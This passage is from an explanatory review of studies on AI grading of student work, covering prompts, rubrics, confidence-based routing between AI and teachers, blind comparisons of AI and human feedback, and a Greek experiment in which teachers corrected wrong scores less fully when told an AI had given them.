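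The instructions given to the models can change the marks considerably. Sapkota and Murshed first used a strict prompt that told the models to require explicit evidence and complete justification. They found this too harsh and wrote a lenient prompt that told the models to give credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation. The lenient prompt reduced the error on individual questions and on exam totals for all six configurations. The average error on the total fell from 16.3 points to 11.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 12.7 to 8.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended. The researchers wrote the lenient prompt after looking at results from this exam, so it might help less with another lecturer's exam.

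The lenient prompt also lowered the correlation between Gemini's totals and the human totals from 0.58 to 0.34. Gemini's marks were closer to the right level but put the students in a worse order. A university that only needs to rank students would prefer the strict prompt, and one with a fixed pass mark would probably prefer the lenient one.

The AI's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale may be more of a problem than its average harshness. In the Linux study, the instructors gave zero to about 350 answers and full marks to about 557. GPT 5.2, without a rubric, gave zero to 172 and full marks to 260. An exam board can correct average harshness by adding a constant, but to correct marks that bunch in the middle it has to stretch the scale, which also enlarges the AI's random errors.

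### What rubrics and examples add

In 2025, researchers at the University of Georgia had Mixtral, an open model from 2023, score middle-school science answers using rubrics it had written. It was right 33.5% of the time. With human-made rubrics, its accuracy rose to just over 50%. Mixtral often gave credit for keywords. For example, if a pupil mentioned a rise in temperature, it credited the pupil with knowing that particles move faster when heated, which a teacher would not infer from the answer.

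These figures are now history, but rubrics still help newer models. The rubric in the Linux study listed alternative correct commands and the deduction for each common mistake. It raised the intraclass correlation with the instructors for all four models:

| Model | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 |
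| GLM 5 | 0.793 | 0.844 |

With the rubric, GPT 5.2 also came closer to the instructors in how often it gave the lowest and highest marks, with 213 zeros and 381 full marks. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the prompt without a rubric included the correct answer. If it did not, some of the gain came from the answer rather than the marking criteria. Either way, each model's gain was about as large as the gap between the best and worst models, so writing a detailed rubric may help a teacher as much as switching to a better model.

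A vague rubric helps less. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on answers from a master's-level data mining exam. With a bare prompt, the model's QWK was 0.289. Adding a general rubric, which gave only the share of marks for each level of quality, raised this to 0.425. Five marked examples without the rubric raised it to 0.603, but the rubric and examples together gave only 0.506.

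Training the same model further on 3,770 marked answers gave a QWK of 0.677, the highest among the models the researchers trained before adding any routing. But it awarded 1.87 points too many on average, on questions worth 5, 8 or 10 points, so they chose Qwen-2.5-7B instead, which had a slightly lower QWK of 0.669 but almost no average error.

### How an AI's confidence decides who marks

Routing depends on the AI being more confident when its scores are right than when they are wrong. CHiL(L)Grader is a complete routing system that also corrects its confidence estimates and retrains on the teacher's marks.

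The simplest way to get a confidence score is to have the model state one alongside its grade. Developers can also run the model several times on the same answer and count how often it gives the same grade. If they have access to the model's internal probabilities, they can instead calculate how likely it was to produce each possible grade, as CHiL(L)Grader does.

The standard test of these confidence scores is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share the model got right. If a model is 80% confident about a group of answers and gets 65% of them right, the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Zero is perfect, and Raikote and colleagues treat anything below 0.1 as acceptable.

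*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on seven open models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-OSS-120B. It used three public collections of student answers: RiceChem (long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (short science answers) and Beetle (short answers about electronics). The models only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion, and they were right about 70% to 78% of the time. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, at 0.166 on average, compared with 0.229 for five repeated runs and 0.235 for internal probabilities. GPT-OSS-120B did best, with an error of 0.100.

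Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, got a different ranking with gpt-oss-20b on SciEntsBank. Repeated runs had the lowest calibration error (0.029), followed by stated confidence (0.051) and internal probabilities (0.096). One reason may be that Cong and colleagues first adjusted each signal using human marks, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw numbers. Both teams found that internal probabilities were poorly calibrated. CHiL(L)Grader starts from these probabilities, so its correction step matters a lot.

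**Correcting it.** Temperature scaling divides the model's raw values for the possible scores by a single number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

confidence in score g = exp(z_g / T) / (sum of exp(z_h / T) over all possible scores h)

Here z_g is the raw value for score g. Suppose the raw values for 0, 1 and 2 marks are 0, 2 and 4. With T = 1, the confidence in 2 marks is 87%. With T = 2 it drops to 67%, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 98%. The model gives 2 marks in every case, because dividing the raw values by a positive number never changes their order. Developers try many values of T on answers that people have already marked and keep the one with the lowest calibration error.

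Raikote and colleagues describe overconfidence as the main problem, and the best T was above 1 on two of their three collections. On the data mining answers it was 0.337, which means the raw confidence was too low. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error on these answers from 0.270 to 0.094. Lowering every model's confidence as a precaution would have made calibration worse on this collection.

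**Setting the cut-off.** Developers try several cut-offs on marked answers and record what share of answers clears each one and how accurately the AI scores them. A higher cut-off usually gives fewer but more accurate automatic scores. On the data mining answers, 17.6% cleared a cut-off of 0.5, with a QWK of 0.916, and 35.1% cleared a cut-off of 0.4, with a QWK of 0.882.

A cut-off of 0.5 would be of little use for many other models, because most of their confidence scores are high. Of the stated confidences and internal probabilities that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues collected, 86% were above 0.8. When they ran a model five times, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers. Even GPT-OSS-120B's confidence was only a rough guide to whether its decision was correct. A correct decision had a higher confidence than an incorrect one about two times in three.

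This limits how much marking a school can automate. If at most 5% of the automatic marks may be wrong, GPT-OSS-120B could mark 11.5% of the SciEntsBank answers without a teacher. The best result in the study was 19.5%, for Llama-3.3-70B. The long chemistry answers were harder to automate: even with 10% errors allowed, the four larger models could mark only about 4% of them on average, using the models' self-reported confidence to choose which ones.

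Cong and colleagues did much better on SciEntsBank by adding information from human marks. They grouped answers with similar wording and checked how consistently people had marked each group, on the theory that mixed marks suggest ambiguous answers. A separate program combined this consistency measure with the three confidence signals and the length of the answer. gpt-oss-20b was right on 70.4% of all answers, and on about 90% of those left after the least certain 40% were set aside. If people then marked 15% of the set-aside answers wrongly, the routing formula would give 12 wrong scores in 100, compared with 15 if people marked everything.

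By subtraction, the model must have been wrong on about 59% of the answers set aside, a higher error rate than random guessing would give on a yes-or-no decision. The combined measure had evidently learned from the human marks where the model goes wrong, so it was partly grading the answers itself. A school could build such a measure too, but someone would first have to mark a sample of the answers. The researchers used a tenth of theirs, about 456.

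**Retraining.** CHiL(L)Grader retrains on the teacher's scores for the uncertain answers, mixed with older marked answers to similar questions. The older answers are included because a model that trains only on the latest corrections can lose what it learned earlier. Without them, a version built on Llama-3.1-8B fell from a QWK of 0.863 on one batch to 0.025 on the next. The system sets T again after each round.

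### How well CHiL(L)Grader worked

Raikote and colleagues say in their summary that the system scores 35% to 65% of answers at a QWK of at least 0.80, but their detailed results, all with Qwen-2.5-7B, support a weaker claim. DAMI is the data mining exam, and EngSAF is a collection of engineering answers scored from 0 to 2.

| Answers | Rounds of retraining | Share the AI kept | QWK on those answers | AI's QWK on the rest |
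|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI | 1 | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| SciEntsBank | 1 | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| SciEntsBank | 2 | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| SciEntsBank | 3 | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| EngSAF, cut-off 0.5 | 3 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| EngSAF, cut-off 0.8 | 3 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |

QWK on SciEntsBank never reached 0.80, and no result above 0.80 covers more than 44.6% of the answers. The 65% seems to come from the 35% to 65% range of shares that the researchers considered practical when they chose a cut-off. In the second round on SciEntsBank, QWK on the answers the AI kept fell from 0.764 to 0.410 on a new batch. In a real exam, no teacher would have marked those answers, so the drop would have gone unnoticed.

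The DAMI result is the best evidence that the routing works. The QWK was 0.347 higher on the answers the AI kept than on those it passed to the teacher. The AI's scores were also closer to the human scores on the answers it kept, with an error of 0.70 points compared with 2.17 on the others. It would have scored 81% of the 85 answers it passed on wrongly, so the teacher's time would mostly have gone where it was needed.

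The AI kept only 46 answers, though, and was more than a point out on five of them. The researchers also compared cut-offs on the same 131 answers they used for the final result, so the chosen one may look better than it would on a new exam. The system did much worse on questions it had not seen in training, which matters to teachers who write new questions each year. Counting both the answers it kept and those it passed on, its QWK was 0.474 on unseen questions and 0.719 on familiar ones.

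### The teacher in these experiments is a stored score

These routing experiments simulate the teacher's marking. When CHiL(L)Grader sends an answer to a person, the software looks up the answer's existing score and counts it as correct. On the 131 DAMI answers, this reduces the average error from about 1.65 points to 0.24. Most of the improvement comes from the assumption that human marking is perfect. This kind of test cannot show whether the 15% human error rate in the earlier examples is too high or too low for a real course.

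Stored scores also don't reflect how tiredness or hurry would affect a teacher's marking. The original markers saw easy and difficult answers mixed together, while a teacher in a routing system would get mostly difficult ones. Teachers might mark these more carefully than usual because there are fewer of them, or they might lose their sense of what an ordinary answer looks like. Stored scores don't reflect anchoring either. In the researchers' illustration, the AI proposes 3 out of 5 with low confidence and a teacher corrects it to 4. If teachers in a real course could see the 3, they would not make some of those corrections.

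Retraining could make this worse. If a teacher accepted a wrong 3, the next round of training would treat it as correct, and the model would become more confident in its mistake. CHiL(L)Grader also sets T again using the answers whose scores it has accepted. This is possible in the experiment only because those answers already have human scores. A real course would have to pay someone to mark a sample of the answers that the AI was supposed to mark in the teachers' place. Raikote and colleagues list a trial in live exams as future work.

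## Which score teachers choose when they cannot see its source

Unlike CHiL(L)Grader's simulated teacher, real teachers may prefer the AI's score to the human one. In *Human or AI?*, Khan, Liow and Ang (2025) showed 33 teachers in Singapore several scores for the same piece of work, including a hybrid score, without saying where each came from, and asked which one they agreed with.

### The Singapore experiment

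The teachers judged journey maps, which are posters that show what a person does and feels while using a product or service, and where things go wrong. The posters came from a module on design thinking, a way of solving problems that starts from what users need, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where the researchers work. The rubric gave each poster 1 to 5 points each for empathy with the user, identifying the user's difficulties ("pain points") and ways to fix them, and visual communication.

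Several TAs marked the posters independently, but they could discuss unclear cases on a shared online board, and an instructor reviewed the final marks. The "TA score" was therefore closer to a moderated mark than to one junior marker's opinion. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, given the rubric and a prompt that the researchers had tuned on ten posters already marked by TAs. The hybrid score was the unweighted average of the TA and AI scores on each criterion.

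Of the teachers, 29 came from secondary schools and 4 from pre-university institutions, and 28 had taught for more than ten years. Chemistry and physics were their most common subjects. At a workshop in June 2025, they did two 45-minute tasks. They first marked ten posters by hand with the rubric. Then, for ten different posters, they saw the three scores without labels, in random order, and picked the one they agreed with most.

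The first task allowed the researchers to compare the AI and the TAs with a benchmark, which they call the instructor's scores:

| Criterion | AI: exact agreement | AI: kappa | TAs: exact agreement | TAs: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 20% | −0.026 | 30% | 0.091 |
| Pain points | 20% | −0.039 | 30% | 0 |
| Visual communication | 50% | 0.242 | 40% | 0.118 |

With ten posters, each 10% of agreement is one poster. Across the three criteria, the AI matched the benchmark on 9 of 30 scores and the TAs on 10. The kappas imply chance agreement of 22% to 34%, so neither the AI nor the TAs did much better than chance on empathy and pain points. Even the highest kappa, 0.242, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243).

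The AI gave every poster about 4 for empathy, regardless of the benchmark score, and tended to overrate the pain points. In the tests on marked work, models also avoided the highest and lowest scores.

In the second task, the TA score got the most votes on six posters, the AI score on four, and the hybrid score on none. The table gives the share of votes for each score.

| Poster | TA | AI | Hybrid |
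|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| B | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| C | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| D | 18% | 68% | 13% |
| E | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| F | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| G | 61% | 16% | 24% |
| H | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| I | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| J | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Average | 46% | 35% | 18% |

These percentages can't all come from 33 voters, because one figure for poster H is 50% and half of 33 is not a whole number. They fit 38 votes on each of the first nine posters and 31 or 32 on the last, so perhaps some teachers submitted the form twice or a few other people at the workshop filled it in.

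### Do the votes show that teachers trust people more?

Khan and colleagues conclude that teachers consistently place more trust in TA scoring, but the TA score led the AI score on only six of the ten posters, which is weak support. If each poster's leader were decided by a fair coin, the TA score would lead on six or more about 38% of the time. Chance would become a poor explanation only if the TA score led on at least nine, which would happen about 1% of the time. Some of the leads were also narrow. If there were 38 voters, the AI score led on poster A by 17 votes to 15, and the TA score led the hybrid score on poster F by 15 votes to 12.

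Pooling all the votes doesn't support the conclusion either, because votes on the same poster are not independent. Every voter saw the same poster and the same three scores. It is more useful to compare posters, and the TA score's share of the votes ranged from 16% to 81% across them. Its average lead over the AI score was 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13.

The votes also can't show "trust" in TAs, because the teachers didn't know which scores came from TAs. They measure which score was closest to the teacher's own opinion of the poster, and teachers often had a clear opinion. Most of them backed the TA score on poster J and the AI score on poster D. Choosing the TA score doesn't show that they recognised better marking either, because the TAs themselves had barely agreed with the benchmark.

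It is also unclear whose marks served as the benchmark. Khan and colleagues say in their method that they used the instructor's original marks from the university module, but when they report the results, they describe averages of the workshop teachers' marks. An average of 33 marks is rarely a whole number, so anyone would struggle to match it exactly, and the low figures would be weak evidence about the AI or the TAs. If the benchmark was one instructor's marks, the low figures mean that the TAs and the instructor disagreed about two marks in three.

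In a survey and a group discussion after the two tasks, the teachers' comments were more mixed than the researchers' conclusion. Teachers liked that the AI was fast and consistent and gave reasons for its scores. Several thought students could use it to improve a draft without waiting for a teacher, and one wanted AI as "a buddy for teaching or learning". But they doubted its accuracy, especially where a poster's meaning depended on its pictures, and they had noticed that it scored generously some posters they had marked low.

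Most of the teachers also criticised hand marking as slow and tedious, perhaps partly because they had just spent 45 minutes marking ten posters by hand. One blamed assessors' "personal emotions" for some of the differences between markers. Another participant said that members of the same group had applied different standards, which fits the low agreement in the first task. Others valued the arguments about standards because they clarified what the rubric meant, and thought hand marking was fairer because the marker engaged more with the work. Some suggested training the AI to imitate an individual teacher's marking, while others doubted that it could ever judge creativity.

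### Why an average rarely wins a vote

The hybrid score did not win on any poster. Khan and colleagues suggest that teachers liked the averages less because these "lacked contextual grounding", but an average would usually lose this kind of vote even if it were the best score available.

Suppose each teacher chooses the score nearest to the mark they would have given. If the TA score is t and the AI score is higher by d, the hybrid is t + d/2. The hybrid is nearest only for teachers whose own mark falls between t + d/4 and t + 3d/4, the points halfway between the hybrid and each of the other scores. This range covers the middle half of the gap. Teachers with lower marks, including those below t, choose the TA score, and teachers with higher marks choose the AI score.

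Take a poster with a TA score of 2, an AI score of 4 and a hybrid of 3, and five teachers whose own marks are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4:

| Score on offer | Votes | Average distance from the teachers' marks | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA: 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| AI: 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Hybrid: 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The hybrid comes last in the vote, although it is the closest to the teachers' marks overall. It would beat either of the other scores in a two-way vote. If teachers chose between only the TA score and the hybrid, those who would give 3, 4 and 4 would choose the hybrid, so it would win by three votes to two. It would beat the AI score by the same margin. It loses the three-way vote because the TA score takes votes from it on one side and the AI score takes votes on the other.

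The hybrid score is at an even greater disadvantage when the gap between the TA's and the AI's scores is small. If the TA gives 3 and the AI gives 4, the hybrid is 3.5, which is the nearest score only for teachers who would give between 3.25 and 3.75 themselves. Teachers who think in whole points would never give such a mark.

If the teachers' marks for that poster follow a bell curve centred on 3.5, with a standard deviation of one point, the hybrid equals their average mark. No other single score could suit them better, but the hybrid still gets only 20% of the votes, against 40% each for the TA score and the AI score. In Singapore the hybrid averaged 18%. The match could be a coincidence, because the gaps between the real scores may have been different, but a hybrid getting about a fifth of the votes does not mean that teachers dislike averages.

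None of this proves that the Singapore hybrid was a good score. The teachers did not mark the second set of posters themselves, so nobody knows how far each of the three scores was from the marks they would have given. Averaging may also have added nothing to what the TAs already knew. If the AI gave about 4 for empathy to every poster in the second set, as it did in the first, averaging moved every TA score halfway towards 4, which kept the posters in the same order and halved the differences between them. To test an average, researchers could have teachers mark the work first and then measure how far each score is from the teachers' marks, or offer teachers the scores two at a time.

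### What the vote means for routing and review

Khan and colleagues recommend that AI score the work first and that teachers or TAs then moderate the scores. The experiment did not test this kind of review, because the hybrid score that the teachers voted on was an average computed without anyone looking at the poster again.

Whether teachers preferred the AI's score or the TAs' clearly depended on the poster, so the votes can be used to estimate how much routing could gain. A perfect router would give the AI's score to posters A, B, D and H and the TA score to the other six. On average, 59% of the votes went to the score this router would pick, compared with 46% for always using the TA score and 35% for always using the AI score. The 59% is an optimistic upper limit, because this router picks the winners after the vote. A real router would have to identify the four posters in advance from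 the AI's confidence, and the earlier tests showed that this can be unreliable.

The vote shows which score teachers prefer, but a reviewer sees one score and decides whether it is good enough to keep, so a score can be kept even if it is nobody's first choice. Suppose the five teachers in the example would keep any score within a point of their own mark. Three of them would keep the AI's 4, although only two voted for it, and all five would keep the hybrid score. Reviewers will therefore probably accept scores more often than the vote shares suggest, even without anchoring. Reviewers also usually know that the score came from an AI, and The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which that label changed how they treated a wrong score.

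### Blind comparisons of written comments

We learn more about review from blind comparisons of comments, because some include comments that a person wrote with an AI draft in view. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports one from a machine learning course at a US university. After grading an answer, a TA sometimes saw a draft comment by OpenAI's o4-mini model, which they could send, edit or ignore. Two instructors and a head TA, none of whom had taken part, later compared 105 pairs of finished comments without knowing which had started from an AI draft. The comments in each pair were on two answers to the same question that had received the same grade.

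The experts preferred the AI-assisted comment in 61.9% of pairs and the unassisted one in 3.8%, and had no preference in 34.3%. When they preferred the AI-assisted comment, the preference was usually mild (84.6%), and they cited specificity as a reason in 90.8% of cases and correctness in only 12.3%. So the drafts made the comments more detailed but rarely more accurate, though the experts found no errors in either kind.

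The comparison covers only answers on which a TA chose to comment. It also applies to a design in which the TAs finished grading before they saw the AI's draft. The instructors had requested this order, which is a sensible way to keep the draft from anchoring the grade.

A smaller study shows why someone might want AI comments without AI grades. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a graduate TA, an undergraduate TA and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini grade and comment on 30 students' answers to a hard five-part proof question. When rating the quality of the solution, the two TAs chose the same rubric level for 86.7% of the parts. The AI agreed with the graduate TA on 67.3% and with the undergraduate on 62.7%. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, the TAs agreed 93.3% of the time, but the AI agreed with either of them only 33.3% of the time.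 The AI often found real mistakes but penalized them more harshly than the TAs did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

The researchers then showed the comments, unlabelled and in random order, to 13 former TAs of the course, who ranked them alongside the option of writing a comment from scratch. This is how the 81 rankings with all four options came out:

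| Option | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comment | 28 | 23 | 2.46 |
| Graduate TA's comment | 25 | 17 | 2.35 |
| Undergraduate TA's comment | 15 | 24 | 2.69 |
| Writing from scratch | 13 | 17 | 2.51 |

The AI came first most often, but graduate TAs had the better average rank because the AI also came last more often than they did. As in the Singapore vote, the winner depends on whether you count first choices or distances. The AI's ranks were split because the former TAs liked its detail when a proof had serious errors but found it long-winded when the proof was basically right. Where neither original TA had left a comment, the former TAs preferred to write their own in 60 of 112 rankings.

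Teachers of younger pupils rated AI feedback less favourably, although they were judging an older model. In *Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing* (2026), four English specialists compared comments by GPT-4 Turbo and by human tutors on 56 stories and persuasive pieces by Year 5 pupils at an Australian online tutoring service. They rated each comment from 1 to 5 on six criteria without knowing its source. The tutors scored higher on all six, by 0.07 points (clarity) to 0.43 points (helpfulness), but none of the gaps was statistically significant. Only one specialist rated each script, so the study cannot show how much of the variation came from the raters.

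The specialists' written remarks show a difference that does not appear in the ratings. They criticised tutors' comments as generic 24 times and GPT-4 Turbo's 12 times. But they found nine cases where GPT-4 Turbo made a specific point that was wrong, such as describing a mistake the pupil had not made, and one where a tutor did. They considered these errors especially risky because a precise comment looks trustworthy. A ten-year-old is unlikely to notice that the comment is about something they didn't write.

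A general weakness of preference tests is that readers can prefer feedback that is wrong. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar et al., 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which TAs ranked explanations of programming errors without knowing who wrote them. GPT-3.5 got an average rank of 2.48, almost the same as the best TA's 2.45, although half of its explanations contained at least one incorrect statement. Newer models make fewer such errors, but a blind preference still doesn't show that a comment is true.

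In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, OpenAI's o1 and nine TAs commented on 90 students' explanations of short programs. Three of the researchers scored every comment against five criteria, including whether it pointed out a flaw and whether it avoided giving away the answer. The AI's comments scored higher on average, but one TA often wrote the best comment. This matters more than the average in a course with nine TAs, because a student gets whichever TA happens to mark their work. When an LLM scored the comments, it rated the AI's higher than the researchers had, so AI judges are a poor substitute for teachers in this kind of comparison.

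The strongest preference for AI comes from a study of a task other than marking. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law, and preferred AI answers to other professors' answers 75% of the time. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* identifies the AI tools as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. The 75% figure doesn't apply to grading, because judging a particular student's essay is a different task from explaining a legal rule, and the AI can misread what the student wrote.

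### Whether blind judges are really blind

Judges can sometimes tell whether feedback came from an AI or a person even when the source is hidden. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, a pilot study, a blinded reviewer read five comments by an AI and five by a member of staff on the same students' work, and correctly identified all five AI comments and four of the five human ones. Ten comments are too few to show how common this is, but judges who can tell the sources apart may still be influenced by their opinion of AI.

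Other readers do much worse at guessing the source. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each received one unlabelled message about a mathematics learning goal, written by an expert, a fellow trainee or an LLM. They correctly identified the source of 46% of the fellow trainees' messages, 40% of the experts' and 36% of the LLM's, compared with about 33% for random guessing. They based their guesses on the message's length, not its quality. They rated the LLM's message more highly when they thought a person had written it.

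However, their guesses did not affect how they used the advice. After reading the message, the trainees revised the learning goal, using more of the LLM's suggestions (52%) than of the other two sources'. Only the quality of the message, as the researchers had coded it, was significantly associated with how much they used. If the same holds for working teachers, their ratings of AI comments will be a poor guide to how much of the AI's advice they use in their marking.

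The Singapore teachers probably had little idea which score was the AI's, because a score alone gives far fewer clues to its source than a paragraph of comments. They could have identified the hybrid score, though, because it always lay between the other two.

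## Whether teachers correct a wrong score labelled as AI

The Singapore teachers chose between unlabelled scores. A teacher reviewing an AI's marking sees a single score, usually knows that an AI produced it, and has to decide whether to change it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing 1,339 teachers in Greece a plainly wrong score.

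### The Greek experiment

Each teacher read a student's answer to an exercise in their own field, such as mathematics, science or ancient Greek. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, and the page showed a score of 5 out of 10. The page attributed this score to either a colleague or an AI grading system, chosen at random.

It also determined whether the teacher saw good or poor work. In the harsh case, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the suggested score of 5 was three points too low. In the lenient case, only one part was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the suggested 5 was three points too high. No AI had marked the work, but the researchers had checked that ChatGPT made similar mistakes on such exercises.

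The teachers then entered the score they thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues call the distance from this score to the fair one the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's score − fair score|

In the harsh case, a teacher who gives 8 has a gap of 0, and one who leaves the 5 alone has a gap of 3. The average gaps were:

| Case | Fair score | Gap, colleague's label | Gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
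|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

In the harsh case, teachers stayed further from the fair score when they thought an AI had given the 5. In a regression that accounts for the teacher's subject, county, age, education and several other characteristics, the difference is 0.300, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. This is the figure in the headlines. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.200, or 14%.

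Adjusting the estimate is legitimate, but in a randomised experiment it should mostly remove noise, so the rise from 0.200 to 0.300 suggests that the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 36%. Even an effect of 0.300 equals only 3 points on a test marked out of 100.

In the lenient case, the label made no significant difference. The estimate is much less precise than in the strict case, and its interval includes 0.300, so the experiment can't rule out that teachers defer to a generous AI as much as to a strict one. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two cases in a combined model, but the published intervals make this look less certain. If the two estimates were independent, the difference between them would be 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.28, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the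 time.

The public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), also describes a simpler study than the published one. It was written before the survey began and describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, without mentioning harsh and lenient errors. The planned outcome was how close the teachers' scores came to the first grader's. For any score between the suggested one and the fair one, this is the published measure in reverse, because the distances to those two scores always add up to three points.

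Splitting the errors by direction matters more. Averaged over both directions, the gap was almost the same under the colleague's label (1.66) and the AI label (1.70). The private part of the registration may mention the split, and there is good reason for it, since harsh errors hurt students and lenient ones help them. But the main finding rests on one of two comparisons, so it needs replicating.

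### How much of the error survived

Teachers didn't fully correct the wrong score under either label, even though they had the checklist in front of them the whole time. This mattered more than the label, though the headlines mostly left it out. On average, the remaining gap was 46% of the original three-point error for harsh scores labelled as a colleague's, 53% for harsh scores labelled as an AI's, and 60% to 64% for lenient scores.

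If a teacher had marked the good work without seeing the AI's 5 and had given it the fair 8, averaging the two scores would have produced 6.5, which is 1.5 points from the fair score. Teachers who reviewed the AI's harsh score ended up 1.58 points away on average, so their review did no better than averaging would have. A real averaging programme would also have sent the work to another reader because the two scores differed by three points.

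These percentages are only a rough measure of how much error the teachers left uncorrected. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers left the 5 alone and half changed it to 8, or that all of them changed it to 6.5. In the review formula, the first case would count as catching half the errors, and the second as catching every error but correcting each one only halfway.

An absolute gap also counts overshooting as failure. A teacher who gives the good work 10 has the same gap of 2 as a teacher who gives it 6, although the first has clearly not deferred to the 5. Some teachers did overshoot, and Goulas and colleagues found the same effect of the label after excluding their scores. The averages in the table include those scores.

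Some teachers may also have disagreed with the fair score. One might give partial credit for the incorrect part, and another might consider it the most important of the five parts. The label had the same effect when the researchers set the fair score a point higher or lower, so the comparison between labels holds up. But we can't tell from this how far from 8 the teachers' scores would have been if nobody had suggested one.

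The experiment had no group that marked the work without a suggested score, so it measures the effect of the label but not the effect of seeing a suggestion. The suggested 5 is also the middle of the scale, which a hurried teacher might have chosen anyway.

Goulas and colleagues say that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested score, and cite clusters of grades "at the benchmark grade" as evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, though, the benchmark is the fair score, so a cluster there would mean that many teachers had corrected the error completely. The anonymised data are public, so anyone can count how many teachers left the 5 unchanged, a figure that would be more useful to a school than the average gap.

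Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says that the AI label reduced "the likelihood of correction". The published result is about the average size of the remaining error, which could grow even if the same number of teachers corrected the score.

### Who deferred to the AI

In the harsh case, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label separately for different kinds of teacher. It was large and significant for these groups:

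| Group | Extra gap under the AI label |
|---|---|
| Humanities teachers | 0.533 |
| High self-rated technological literacy | 0.486 |
| Under 51 | 0.463 |
| Master's or doctoral degree | 0.442 |

The label's effect was small and indistinguishable from zero for science and mathematics teachers, older teachers, teachers with only a bachelor's degree and teachers with lower technological literacy. It was larger for men (0.394) than for women (0.260), but the difference was not significant. In the lenient case, the label had no significant effect in any group.

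The finding about younger and technologically confident teachers got a lot of attention, because schools might expect those teachers to be the best at supervising AI. But Goulas and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals overlap for some groups, including the age groups, and that readers should treat the differences cautiously. An effect can be significant among younger teachers but not older ones even when the two effects don't differ significantly. The researchers also looked at nine characteristics, which makes it more likely that some pattern appeared by chance.

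Technological literacy is a weak basis for conclusions in any case, because the teachers rated their own. The median rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so many teachers in the lower group probably still considered themselves good with technology.

The result for humanities teachers is easier to explain, because they are used to assignments with no single right answer and may be more willing to believe that another grader had a reason for the 5. But the checklist removed most of the ambiguity, so their deference is harder to defend here than for an essay.

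### What the same teachers said about AI

After the experiment, in a survey about their use of AI and attitudes to it, 48% of the teachers said they used generative AI at least once a week to prepare lessons, while 26% had never tried it. Only 16% actively encouraged colleagues to use it.

The teachers were less positive about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average answer was 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 on whether letting it grade is ethically acceptable. Teachers disagreed widely, with standard deviations around 3, so a sizeable minority must have been willing. They had just seen a wrong score that about half of them believed an AI had produced, which may have lowered their opinion.

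Many of them explained their reservations in a comment box. Three quarters of the comments were about ethics, mainly AI's inability to take a student's circumstances into account, and the rest were about technical limits. Teachers mentioned illness and learning difficulties, and one asked how to grade a child from Egypt whose family would marry them off at 12 if the school held them back. These are good reasons for a person to decide what happens to a child, but they have less to do with whether an AI can score five answers on a checklist. A school could let AI do the scoring and leave the decision to a person.

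In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou contrasted these opinions with the teachers' behaviour, saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The experiment doesn't quite show this, because it compares the average scores given by teachers who saw different labels, so we can't tell whether the teachers who deferred were the ones who distrusted AI. The paper itself explains the lenient case by saying that distrust did make teachers more vigilant.

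### Does perceived competence explain the deference?

To find out why the label mattered, Goulas and colleagues had the teachers rate the first grader, whether colleague or AI, on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. The teachers gave these ratings, from −5 to +5, after entering their own score. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

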